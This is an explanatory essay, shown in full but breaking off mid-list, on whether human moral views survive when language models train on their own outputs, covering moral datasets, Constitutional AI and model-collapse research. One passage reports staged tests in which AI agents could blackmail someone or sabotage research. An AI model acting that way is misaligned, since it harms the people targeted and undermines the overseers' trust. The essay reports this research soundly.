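# Keeping or replacing human moral data when AI models train on their own outputs

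## Human moral data and the points where model outputs take its place

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text from a very large body of examples, most of them written by people. After this stage, called pretraining, developers train the model further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Both stages affect how it responds to moral questions. Developers increasingly use models to write material for this training, including stories about good conduct and verdicts on which of two answers does less harm. The next model learns from that material and may then write some of the material used to train its successor. The ethical question is whether models trained this way keep the range of moral views people hold, and how much it helps to keep training them on the original human writing.

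In each training round, developers train a model, the model writes new data, and developers use those data in the next round. Synthetic data are text or verdicts that a model writes and developers then use for training. Each round can start from a fresh model or continue training the same one.

### Moral text and moral judgments

Human moral data come in two kinds. Moral text is writing in which people describe a situation, argue about it or give advice. Moral judgments are verdicts on cases.

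A single forum post can supply both moral text and a moral judgment. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. One poster had opened the door to a salesperson, said "Sorry, not interested" and closed it again. A friend called this rude, but the poster thought it had saved both parties some time. This account is moral text, with a reason on each side. Seven readers voted, and all of them put the salesperson in the wrong. Their votes are the moral judgment, recorded without any reasons. A model could learn one without the other, so a training loop could in principle preserve how often people condemn an act while losing the arguments they give, or the reverse.

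The *Scruples* collection has 32,766 such anecdotes and 626,714 verdicts, with a median of eight verdicts per anecdote. The forum grew from 234 posts in 2014 to 134,915 in 2020, according to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026).

Other researchers paid people to write moral data from scratch. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, showed crowd workers 104,000 one-line situations and collected 292,000 rules of thumb that the situations brought to mind, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Rules for the same situation can conflict. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", workers wrote both that injuring people is wrong and that wanting revenge is acceptable. They also estimated how many people would agree with each rule, but these estimates can't replace a count of how many people actually disagree. The project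 covered only the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America.

The largest of these collections is the Commonsense Norm Bank, with 1.7 million judgments. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, built it to train Delphi, a model that returns short verdicts ("helping a friend" is good, "helping a friend spread fake news" is bad). The bank contains less independent human judgment than its size suggests, because Jiang and colleagues assembled it from existing datasets. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critical response, traces three of those datasets wholly or substantially to r/AmITheAsshole, and one of the three is built on another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) points out that the bank's creators released it as a record of what participants thought, not as a standard of right conduct.

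The most relevant difference between these collections is how they handle disagreement. *Scruples* stores the whole tally of votes. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. They had workers relabel the examples and then removed scenarios with low agreement. For the longer scenarios, which came from Reddit, they kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. They put about 1,000 contentious cases in a separate set to test whether models could detect a dispute.

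That was a sensible choice for the test of basic moral knowledge that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted, but it makes ETHICS a poor store of minority views. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) similarly complain in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that datasets of this type favour simple scenarios with clear answers, while people often ask language models about complex matters without clear answers. A developer who fed ETHICS back into training every round would reinforce consensus, and nothing in its main set would teach the model that one person in five disagreed about something.

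Most of the human judgment that has gone into commercial chatbots comes in a less visible form, the preference label. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three steps. People assess a model's outputs, often by choosing the better of two. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those assessments. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. A rater who prefers one answer about abortion to another, for example, has made a moral judgment, even if told only to pick the better answer. González Barman and colleagues argue that who the raters are therefore matters a good deal. Klingefjord and colleagues describe them as a small set of paid contractors who take instructions from an even smaller set of company employees.

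### Where models already supply the judgments

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, removed human labels for harm from this procedure. The researchers started with a model that had been trained on human ratings to be helpful, and tried to make it harmless. In the first phase, the model answered a provocative prompt, criticised its answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers had written 16 principles and drew one at random for each revision. They then trained a model on the rewritten answers.

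In the second phase, the new model produced two answers to each prompt. Another model, the feedback model, received both answers and a principle, and picked the less harmful answer. Crowd workers had previously done this job.

Bai and colleagues then trained the preference model (their name for the reward model) on 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labeled by people and 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labeled by the feedback model. A model thus replaced people in judging harm, the more obviously moral half, while people still judged helpfulness. Bai and colleagues could have mixed human and model labels for harm as well, but they note that they left the human ones out to show that the technique worked.

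People still influenced the moral half of the training data, but less directly. They wrote the principles, which Bai and colleagues admit they chose in a "fairly ad hoc" way. They also wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts, and a model wrote the other 140,335. Crowd workers compared the finished models. Whatever the feedback model had learned about harm came from human text.

How a developer formats labels can affect whether a close moral call is still recorded as close, which bears directly on minority views. In the same work, the researchers trained on the feedback model's probabilities instead of recording each comparison as a flat win for one answer. This kept near-ties as near-ties and gave much better results. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities jumped to nearly 0 or 1. The researchers then limited them to between 40 and 60 percent, because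 without that limit the trained model gave more extreme responses.

Constitutional AI as published in 2022 was one pass through the pipeline, with no second generation. Anthropic's more recent accounts describe something closer to a loop. In *Claude's new constitution*, a post from January 2026, Anthropic says its model Claude uses the constitution, now a long document about the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, to construct several kinds of synthetic data. These include documents that help a model learn the constitution, conversations to which it might be relevant, responses in line with it, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can use all of them to train future versions of Claude. The post gives no proportions, so an outsider can't tell how much human moral judgment is used alongside this material. Human writing is clearly still part of the training, because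 the constitution cites its role there as the reason Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes in the most detail how such data are made. Its "difficult advice" dataset consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The researchers split the constitution into sections and generated scenarios from them. Claude drafted the user's message and reviewed it for quality, then wrote a first response under an instruction to follow the constitution. Finally, Claude reread the exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the response to fit that section better.

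Most of the benefit came from that last rewrite, in which a model grades and corrects model-written moral advice. The researchers tested the resulting models in staged situations where an AI agent could blackmail someone or sabotage research. Leaving out the final rewrite raised the rate of misconduct nineteenfold, to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misconduct by training models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They report that Anthropic has changed its safety training using these methods, though most of the published experiments used the older models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

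So there is good evidence that synthetic moral data can improve behaviour on tests like these. But blackmail is an easy moral case, and we can infer little from a lower blackmail rate about the range of views a model expresses where people disagree.

It is also unclear how long the effects of such training last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews the studies so far and finds mixed results. In some, the effects persist through later reinforcement learning (training by reward), while in another they tend to disappear during training for reasoning.

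The same human moral verdicts could teach a model different values depending on the synthetic text it trained on first, so counting the human items in the training data may not be enough. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, which experimented on small open models, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different synthetic documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences by the value of affordability, the other by attachment to America. Both copies then trained on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards the first preferred cheaper things in unrelated areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Applying this result to moral verdicts is an extrapolation from a toy case, and it assumes that they behave like cheese preferences.

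### Replacement, accumulation and replay

Suppose developers start with a fixed set of human moral data and run three rounds of training. After the first round, they have three basic options for what to do with that data.

| | Round 1 trains on | Round 2 trains on | Round 3 trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | human data | outputs of model 1 | outputs of model 2 |
| Accumulation | human data | human data + outputs of model 1 | human data + outputs of models 1 and 2 |
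| Replay, at a 10% share | human data | 10% human data, 90% outputs of model 1 | 10% human data, 90% outputs of model 2 |

Under replacement, human verdicts reach the third model only through the outputs of the two earlier models. Under accumulation, all data stay in the pool, but the human fraction shrinks as synthetic data are added. Replay keeps that fraction, called the replay share, constant. The idea comes from research on neural networks that learn one task after another, where training on stored examples of old tasks keeps the network from overwriting what it learned from them.

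Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training mixture at round *t* as

D_t = (1 − λ_t) D_0 + λ_t p_t

where D_0 is the distribution of the human data, p_t is the distribution of what the current model writes, and λ_t is the weight on synthetic data. Replacement sets λ to 1 once the first round is over. Replay fixes it somewhere below 1, and the replay share is 1 − λ. Accumulation doesn't quite fit the formula, since its pool also contains the outputs of earlier models, but the synthetic weight in it climbs towards 1 if every round adds the same amount.

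A developer can use human data at one stage of training and model outputs at another. Bai and colleagues used a model trained on human text but took every harm label from a model.

Xie and Hu define model collapse as a decline in a generative model's performance as training uses more and more synthetic data, and they report that keeping real data in the mix can mitigate it. Performance is too coarse a measure for moral views, because a model could keep writing fluent, well-argued moral advice even after a position that a fifth of people hold has disappeared from everything it writes. Narrowing is a better word for this loss of variety in the moral views a model expresses, with the rare views disappearing first.

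### One hundred judges

To illustrate narrowing, suppose 100 people judge whether it was permissible for a son to keep a terminal diagnosis from his father so that the father could enjoy a last holiday. Twenty say it was permissible and 80 say it was wrong.

The answers of the 20 percent who said "permissible" can be lost before any model trains on them. The rules Hendrycks and colleagues used for their Reddit scenarios would exclude a case that split 80 to 20 from the main dataset. A developer who stored only the majority verdict would record the case as "wrong". This example therefore assumes that the developer stores the full tally, as Lourie and colleagues did, and that the first model learns it perfectly. When asked about the son many times, the model answers "permissible" one time in five.

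The model then writes 100 new verdicts for the next round. By chance, 16 of them might be "permissible", or 25. The next model learns that figure as if it were the truth, and its own sample varies around it. This variation, called random loss from sampling, has no consistent direction. But if a round happens to contain no "permissible" verdicts and the developer has discarded the earlier data, the next training set will contain no evidence that anyone took the son's side.

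Systematic tilt, by contrast, is a difference, in the same direction every round, between the data a model trains on and the data it writes or keeps. The way developers draw text from a model can cause it. Xie and Hu explain that a low "temperature", a setting that makes a model favour its most likely outputs, prunes rare outputs from the text that trains the next model. In the extreme, a model that always gives its most likely verdict would condemn the son 100 times out of 100 after a single round. A judge that picks which answers enter the next round, and slightly favours stern ones, would have a similar but slower effect.

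Running the whole loop many times from the same starting point helps distinguish the effect of sampling from that of a tilt. Sampling scatters the results to either side of 20 percent, while a tilt moves them all in one direction. Writing more verdicts per round reduces the scatter but not the tilt.

Human labels can also be biased. Bai and colleagues found that their earlier models, which had learned from human harm labels, often dodged sensitive questions with a canned refusal. They attributed this partly to their own instructions, which asked crowd workers simply to choose the more harmless answer, because few answers are more harmless than an evasive one. Reusing those labels in every training round would reintroduce the same preference for evasion, even though the labels came from real people.

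## Replacing the original data versus adding to it

When model outputs replace the original data, a model can lose a minority view even if it learns its training data perfectly and nothing in the process favours the majority. In the example of the son who hid his father's diagnosis, the share of "permissible" verdicts starts at 20 percent. Sampling alone moves that share up or down each round, and in some runs it reaches zero and can't recover.

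Rarer views disappear sooner. If 20 of 100 judges hold a view, the chance that a batch of 100 verdicts leaves it out is negligible. The chance is about 1 in 170 if five judges hold it, and more than 1 in 3 if only one does.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove that all outputs eventually become identical if each model learns its training set exactly and trains only on a limited sample of the previous model's outputs. The chance that a particular output is the one that survives equals its share of the original data. In the example, 80 percent of runs end with a model that always condemns the son, and the other 20 percent end with one that always excuses him.

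Replacing the original human data doesn't make models sterner on average unless there is a systematic bias in that direction. If many developers each ran the loop separately, their models would still disagree with one another, but each model would lose the range of views in the human data, and a user who talked to only one model wouldn't see the disagreement.

### How fast disagreement disappears

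The speed depends on how many verdicts each model writes. The following arithmetic is an illustration, and no study reports it.

Let D be the chance that two random verdicts from the same model differ. At the start D is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32. The next model gives verdicts in the same proportions as the 100 in its training set, so drawing two verdicts from it is like picking two items from that set. One time in 100, both picks land on the same item and can't differ. Otherwise they are two independent verdicts of the previous model, which differ with probability D. On average, then,

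D_new = (1 − 1/100) × D_old

Expected disagreement shrinks by 1 percent each round, so it halves in about 69 rounds and falls to about 5 percent of its starting level after 300.

With 100 verdicts a round, disagreement would take 69 rounds to halve, and with 10,000 it would take nearly 7,000. Either is a lot of rounds, since each one means training a model. But few specific dilemmas are likely to get even 100 verdicts. The anecdotes in *Scruples* have a median of eight, and at eight verdicts a round, disagreement would halve in about five rounds. That estimate probably overstates the danger, since a real model also generalises from similar cases.

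### Early and late collapse in a language model

Shumailov and colleagues call it "early model collapse" when a model starts to lose rare content. In late model collapse, the model has converged on outputs that look little like the original data, often with much less variety. Unanimity about the son would be the extreme case. Narrowing more closely resembles early collapse. Shumailov told Gizmodo that models at this early stage lose performance "on minority data". He and his colleagues also argue that low-probability events are often relevant to marginalised groups, though they did not test moral text.

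Limited samples are one of three sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues describe. A model may also be too simple for its data. If people fall into two opposed camps on a moral scale and the model can fit only a single peak, it will place many people in the middle, even though nobody holds that position. The training procedure can also introduce errors, even with unlimited data. These errors sometimes offset one another, but Shumailov and colleagues expect them to compound more often than not.

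They also prove a result for bell curves, which describe numerical moral ratings better than they describe yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose each round fits a bell curve to a fixed number of points, then draws the next round's points from that curve. The spread shrinks to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original data grows without limit. For moral ratings, this would mean that a model settles on one exact rating, which could be far from most people's original ratings.

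These proofs cover only pure replacement, so they don't apply to a loop that keeps any original data. Shumailov and colleagues write each round's data as a mixture of outputs from the newest model, data from the previous round, and original data. For the proofs, they set the last two to zero. The article as first published misprinted this condition, and *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed it.

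They fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so the original data were human writing. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the fine-tuned model continue each block with 64 tokens of its own. The next model then trained on those continuations. They repeated this for nine generations and ran each experiment five times.

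Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity on the original test text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 34 possible next tokens, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the human text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on no original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10 percent of the original text, they report only minor degradation. Their plots show average perplexity on a scale of 32 to 42 for these runs, against 35 to 60 for the runs without original text.

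That is good evidence that a little original data helps, but the runs with original text also made ten passes over their training data, while the others made five. The researchers generated text with a five-way beam search, which looks for likely continuations instead of drawing them at random. This favours common text in every round, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from that systematic bias and how much from random loss. Replacing the data at every stage of training might do more harm, because every generation in this experiment started from a pretrained model that had already learned from a large body of text, and the prompts came from the human dataset.

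Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some text that it would never have produced. Given a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model produced a muddled but relevant passage about Perpendicular Revival architecture. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

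Because the outputs were repetitive, Shumailov and colleagues tried penalising repetition. Perplexity doubled compared with the original runs, and the models remained at least as prone to collapse. The penalty pushed the models towards continuations to which they assigned lower probability, and the next generation learned from those. A developer who noticed moral advice becoming monotonous and only demanded more variety might have the same problem, because the more varied verdicts would not necessarily be those that people had originally given.

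Some chains of learners do not degrade in this way. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (2026) studies a simplified kind of neural network in which generations of learners can settle on a stable, structured dataset. The paper calls this outlook more hopeful, but says the theory still needs to be extended to more realistic networks. Stability would be only partly reassuring for moral views, because a set of verdicts can also become stable by losing its exceptions.

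### The same judges when the developer keeps everything

Now suppose the developer keeps all the data, so the pool grows by 100 verdicts each round. As before, each model learns its training data exactly and has no tilt, and the figures are illustrative.

In round k the pool contains k batches of 100 verdicts, and the newest batch is 1/k of the total. Two random picks both land in the newest batch with probability 1/k². They land on the same verdict within it with probability 1/(100k²), and this is the only new way for disagreement to shrink. All other pairs differ as often as two verdicts from the previous model would. So

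D_k = (1 − 1/(100k²)) × D_(k−1)

When new verdicts are added to the original data, the loss of disagreement is 0.25 percent in round 2, 0.11 percent in round 3 and 0.01 percent in round 10. Over an unlimited number of rounds, these losses add up to about 0.6 percent of the original disagreement. With 10 judges and 10 new verdicts a round, the total is about 6 percent, whereas replacing the data each round would remove half the disagreement in under seven rounds.

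By round 100 the human verdicts are only 1 percent of the pool, but the other 99 percent comes mostly from models that stayed close to the human split. The share of "permissible" verdicts will typically end up within about three percentage points of the original 20 percent, however long the loop runs. Replacing the data typically moves that share by four percentage points in a single round.

A view held by only one judge is less secure than these totals suggest. If one judge in 100 holds it, that judge's verdict stays in the pool, so the view can't vanish from the training data. But its share typically ends up about 0.8 points away from the original 1 percent, and could easily fall to a fraction of its original size. Total disagreement would barely change, because most of it comes from views with many more supporters.

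### Why the error stops growing

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar contrast for linear regression, which predicts an output as a weighted sum of inputs. The paper uses abstract numbers, but the inputs could represent the amounts of harm, deception and consent in a case, and the output a moral rating. The task is to recover the true weights, w*, from T noisy examples with d inputs each. Each fitted model then produces new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those outputs.

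The first model's weights are w* + e₁, where e₁ is the error due to noise in the original data. Under replacement, the second model inherits that error and adds its own, so after n rounds the weights are

w_n = w* + e₁ + e₂ + … + e_n

The errors are independent and average zero. On average, their squares therefore add up, and each round contributes the same amount. If σ² is the variance of the noise, the expected squared error is

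replacement: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

Gerstgrasser and colleagues take this formula from earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues. Error grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Under accumulation, round i trains on i batches of equal size. Because the inputs repeat, fitting the whole pool gives the average of the fits to its separate batches. The older i − 1 batches average out to the previous model's weights, w_(i−1). The newest batch alone would give w_(i−1) + e_i. Hence

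w_i = (i − 1)/i × w_(i−1) + 1/i × (w_(i−1) + e_i) = w_(i−1) + e_i/i

The new error enters with a weight of only 1/i, because the new batch is only 1/i of the data. Squaring turns this into 1/i², and the expected error after n rounds becomes

accumulation: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. However many rounds follow, the error stays below 1.645 times that of the first model, which trained on the original data alone.

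Accumulation also means training on more data each round, which could be the real reason for its success. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a variant of replacement in which round i trains on i times as many examples, all of them fresh from the latest model. The new noise then adds 1/i instead of 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows roughly like the logarithm of n. That growth is slow, but it has no ceiling. The formulas give these errors, as multiples of the first model's:

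| Rounds | Replacement | Replacement with ever larger datasets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | no ceiling | 1.64 |

The benefit therefore comes partly from having more data and partly from keeping the old data. However, the ceiling on error is a multiple of the first model's error, so it is low only if the first model was accurate. If there were too little original data to determine the weights, accumulation would preserve a poor estimate.

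Linear regression is much simpler than a language model, but Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, show that the same bound holds for a wide family of statistical models when the datasets are large. The family includes logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, and models built on the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions. They find that all these models behave like linear regression in suitable coordinates. The tally of verdicts on the son is a binomial case. If we treat the 100 judges as a sample of the public, the squared error in the share of "permissible" verdicts ends at about 1.64 times its starting value, very close to the bound.

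Dey and Donoho's proof requires each generation to add the same number of examples. It also assumes that the inputs come from a known distribution, so the models learn only the outputs. They say they chose these assumptions for clarity rather than generality. The assumption about inputs would matter for moral data when a model writes the dilemma as well as the advice, as Claude did for Anthropic's "difficult advice" dataset. The range of dilemmas can then narrow too, which the proof doesn't cover.

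Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, returned to the bell curves that Shumailov and colleagues had used and let the data accumulate. With n points in each round, the expected variance no longer shrinks to zero. It tends to

σ₀² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

where σ₀² is the original variance. For n = 100 this preserves 98.4 percent of the variance, and for n = 10 about 84 percent. The formula comes from multiplying the factors 1 − 1/(nk²) for every k from 1 upwards, and these are the factors in the example of the judges. Kazdan and colleagues begin at k = 1 because their real data are already a sample from some wider distribution. The example treats the 100 judges as the whole truth and begins at k = 2, which is why its losses are smaller, at 0.6 and 6 percent.

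Kazdan and colleagues also found a case in which accumulation fails, though very slowly. Kernel density estimation draws a smooth curve through data by placing a small bump over each point. If the width of the bumps stays fixed, every round spreads the curve a little more, and the error eventually grows without limit even when the developer keeps all the data. They prove that narrowing the bumps as the dataset grows prevents this. The case shows that the bounds depend on errors cancelling out over time.

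### Stories, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also compared replacement and accumulation in neural networks. For their language models, they trained a GPT-2 with 9 million parameters and three versions of Llama 2 with about 12, 42 and 125 million from scratch on TinyStories, which contains 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. In every later round, they generated a new dataset of the same size, used it to either replace the old data or add to them, and trained a fresh model. They sampled at temperature 1.0, at which a model draws words at the rates it has learned, and at 0.3.

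They measured cross-entropy loss, which is low when a model predicts held-out stories well:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulation | Round 4, replacement | Round 10, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, temperature 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Largest Llama 2, temperature 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not reported |

Replacing the original data made every model worse, and far worse at the low temperature. In a story from the tenth round of replacement, even the moral was incoherent: "She knew that sharing is always easy to share her meal with her mom."

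Under accumulation, the loss fell, although the formula for linear regression predicts that error rises slightly before leveling off. The most likely reason is that the first-round models hadn't finished learning. Each model made one pass over its data, so a bigger pool meant more training. When the researchers used a fifth of the dataset, going from one pass to three cut the first-round loss from 2.56 to 1.99 and reduced the later gain from accumulation from 0.28 to 0.12.

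The experiment's control for dataset size gave the same result as the theory. The GPT-2 model's loss still rose to 2.18 by round 4 when it trained only on synthetic data, but on as much of it as the accumulated pool would hold. That is better than the 2.39 under ordinary replacement but clearly worse than the 1.74 under accumulation. Varying the quality of the first model didn't change the pattern.

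These results are convincing evidence about average performance but weaker evidence about rare content, which has little effect on average loss. Suppose people give a certain verdict once in 100 times, and a model trained on its own outputs ends up giving it once in 1,000. By a quick calculation, this raises the model's average loss across all verdicts by only about 0.014. The improvement from accumulation in the 9-million-parameter model was five times as large, so a model's score could improve even as it came to give a minority verdict only a tenth as often as people do.

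Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse in their theory as test error that grows without limit. They acknowledge that other authors use the word differently, including for convergence on one or a few types of output. Such convergence is more relevant to moral views, and keeping test error bounded doesn't guarantee that a model avoids it.

In the researchers' tests outside language, accumulation worked better for drug molecules than for photographs of faces. With a model that generates the molecules' three-dimensional shapes, accumulation kept the error roughly constant over eight rounds. For the faces, the researchers used variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from it. Feeding in random numbers produces new faces. The original data came from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 images.

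Replacing the original data made the generated faces worse and more alike until they all looked like one face. Adding to the original data instead slowed this decline considerably, but the error kept rising. The faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but minor features, such as glasses and accessories, no longer seemed to appear.

Yet the same model could still reconstruct a photograph of someone wearing glasses, including the glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest that it retained the ability to represent such details, but that they now occupied only a small part of the space it samples to generate new faces. If something similar happens with moral views, a model might accurately restate a minority argument when a user presents it, but almost never produce that argument unprompted. Tests for narrowing would therefore need to examine the model's responses to prompts that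 don't mention the minority view.

It isn't clear why faces fared worse than stories. The autoencoder is a different, older kind of network, so the result may not apply to language models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier image experiment, with another architecture and much less data, in which quality fell quickly even though data accumulated. They leave the discrepancy for future work.

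Kazdan and colleagues repeated the language test with larger models, fine-tuning them instead of training from scratch. They used Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and started from HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset of prompts and responses. Under replacement, each model trained on about 12,500 examples from its predecessor, and the loss on real test data climbed over ten rounds. Under accumulation, the pool grew by about 12,500 examples a round, and all three models avoided collapse. The effect therefore extends beyond tiny models and children's stories. Accumulation requires more computing power each round, though, so a developer with a fixed training budget couldn't use the whole pool every time.

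### Most of the "real" text came from models

In these experiments, "real" data means the data the first model trained on, which for TinyStories was already synthetic. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write the stories, using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. When simply asked for many stories, the models produced very repetitive ones, even at a high temperature. To add variety, Eldan and Li had each story include three random words from a list of about 1,500, along with random features such as a plot twist, a bad ending or "a moral value".

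So two researchers had designed some of the variety that accumulation preserved. A child's story with a moral is moral text of a sort, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories morals on instruction. The dataset also contains far fewer unusual positions than human moral writing does, so there are fewer for a training loop to lose.

Similarly, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that models wrote 94.1 percent of the responses in its dataset and human annotators wrote 5.9 percent. Most of the model-written responses came from three generations of Nvidia's own models. More than 95 percent of the prompts came from people who had shared their ChatGPT conversations. When one of these conversations had several turns, the researchers replaced ChatGPT's earlier answers with those of an Nvidia model.

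About 1,000 human annotators in the United States scored responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with at least three annotators for each response. None of these is a moral category, although helpfulness can involve moral judgment. The researchers also filtered out disagreement. When annotators differed too much, two more scored the response, and the researchers kept the three scores that agreed best. They could also remove all the ratings from annotators who often disagreed with the others. In total, they left out about half of all annotations. As with ETHICS, this filtering is reasonable if disagreement is mostly error, but otherwise it discards minority views.

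Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the text and measured how well the models predicted text. They report no test of whether the human ratings, or the differences between raters, survived. Their experiment is good evidence that accumulation can preserve a mostly machine-written style of answering, but it provides little evidence about human judgments.

In the language experiments, Shumailov and colleagues began with human writing but didn't test full accumulation, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues and Kazdan and colleagues tested accumulation with mostly or entirely machine-written text. Of the experiments described here, only the test on CelebA photographs combined accumulation with varied records of real people, and glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

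The bounds hold whether the first verdicts came from humans or a model, so accumulation preserves whatever the developer put in the pool first. If the developer starts with the 100 human verdicts on the son, the share of "permissible" stays near 20 percent. If the developer starts with verdicts from an earlier model whose share has already fallen to 5 percent, it stays near 5 percent. If the first batch contains no "permissible" verdicts, keeping every batch won't bring them back.

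## How much original data each round needs

With accumulation, the pool grows every round, so training on all of it costs more each time and the human share falls towards zero. A developer with a limited budget therefore needs to know how much human data each round must contain, and whether the amount or the proportion matters.

### Training on a sample of the pool

Kazdan and colleagues tested a less compute-intensive version of accumulation, in which the developer keeps all the data but trains each new model on a random sample of fixed size. They compared it with replacement and full accumulation in five settings: fitting bell curves, kernel density estimation, linear regression, fine-tuning language models to follow instructions, and pretraining language models on TinyStories.

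In every setting, a fixed budget gave lower error on real test data than replacement and higher error than full accumulation. The error usually levelled off, whereas under replacement it typically kept rising. The three statistical experiments ran for 100 rounds, so the levelling off there is probably not temporary. Kazdan and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget still avoids collapse, by which they mean a decline to the point of uselessness. A model could lose many minority views long before it became useless.

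In the example of the 100 judges, suppose the pool grows by 100 verdicts a round, but each model trains on only 100 verdicts picked at random from it. Counting pairs of verdicts as before, expected disagreement falls by about 1.9 percent in total, however many rounds follow. That is three times the loss under full accumulation, but replacing the data each round would cause the same loss in two rounds.

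Rare views fare worse than this average suggests. As under replacement, a sample of 100 verdicts will often miss a view that makes up 1 percent of the pool, and a model trained on that sample would never express it. A later model could learn the view again because it would still be in the pool, but people who used the model in between wouldn't encounter it. With 1,000 verdicts in each sample, the chance of missing the view falls to about 1 in 23,000.

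### The number of human examples and their share

Two developers might both use 1 percent human data, one with 100 human examples and the other with 100,000. To find out whether the number or the proportion matters more, Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on HelpSteer2, had it generate 100,000 responses, and kept the 55,000 shortest. They then fine-tuned the model on many mixtures of 128 to 12,000 real examples and up to 40,000 synthetic ones, and measured the loss on real test data.

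After the researchers rescaled each measure to fit the data, the number of real examples alone accounted for 59 percent of the variation in loss, and the proportion of real examples alone accounted for 34 percent. Each measure also added information that the other lacked.

Kazdan and colleagues found that adding about 1,000 synthetic examples lowered the loss when there were 1,024 real examples or fewer. With more real examples than that, adding synthetic data almost always raised the loss. In that range, purely real datasets did better than mixtures containing ten times as many real examples. The researchers infer that removing synthetic data sometimes helps more than collecting additional real data.

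This experiment covered a single round, and models had written most of its "real" responses, so I don't expect the threshold of about 1,000 to apply to moral text.

It is more believable that, in general, synthetic text helps when there are too few human examples to learn from and hinders learning when there are enough.

### Delay or prevention

Researchers disagree about whether a fixed stock of original data can stop degradation. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, trained image generators over several generations in three kinds of loop. In the fully synthetic loop, later models train only on synthetic images. In the synthetic augmentation loop, every model also trains on the same fixed set of real images. In the fresh data loop, each model trains on synthetic images and a new set of real ones.

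In the fully synthetic loop, image quality and variety both declined. Sampling that favoured typical images preserved quality but reduced variety faster. Unbiased sampling made handwritten digits illegible by the tenth generation, while biased sampling kept them legible but left little more than one version of each. The moral equivalent would be a model that gives everyone sensible but nearly identical advice.

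Adding a fixed set of real photographs of faces slowed the decline in quality and variety, but Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that fixed real data only delay an inevitable degradation. In the fresh data loop, quality and variety did not decline as long as each generation received enough new real images.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same results for faces. According to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, the distance between generated and real images had doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took this plateau as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse rather than merely postponing it.

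Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to definitions. They read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse:

- Three concern average error on real data, which may rise catastrophically, rise at all, or rise without limit.
- One concerns scale: a model gains less from additional data than it would if all the data were real.
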